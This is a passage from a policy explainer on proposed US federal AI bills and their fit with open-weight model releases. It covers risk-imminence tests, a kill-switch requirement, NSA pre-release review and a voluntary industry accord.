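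This test fits hosted models better than open ones. Suppose evaluators find in February that a model due for publication in March could help someone make a pathogen, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. A judge might decide the risk isn't near enough. If a plot came to light in June, the judge could order the laboratory to take down its download page, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's July text suits this case somewhat better, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" *risk*, which publication itself could arguably create.

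Other bills vary more widely:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of advanced systems keep a way to suspend them or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Nobody can do that to a downloaded copy, so the duty would amount to a ban on open release unless it covered only copies the developer controls.
- The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a covered model before its first release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* also describes the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices but leave private users alone.
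- A House bill on transparency would exempt "fully open-source" models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. Most open-weight models aren't fully open-source, so they might not qualify.

Federal policy currently relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes safety checks by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may find some Republican support for binding rules, but Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hold the industry back.
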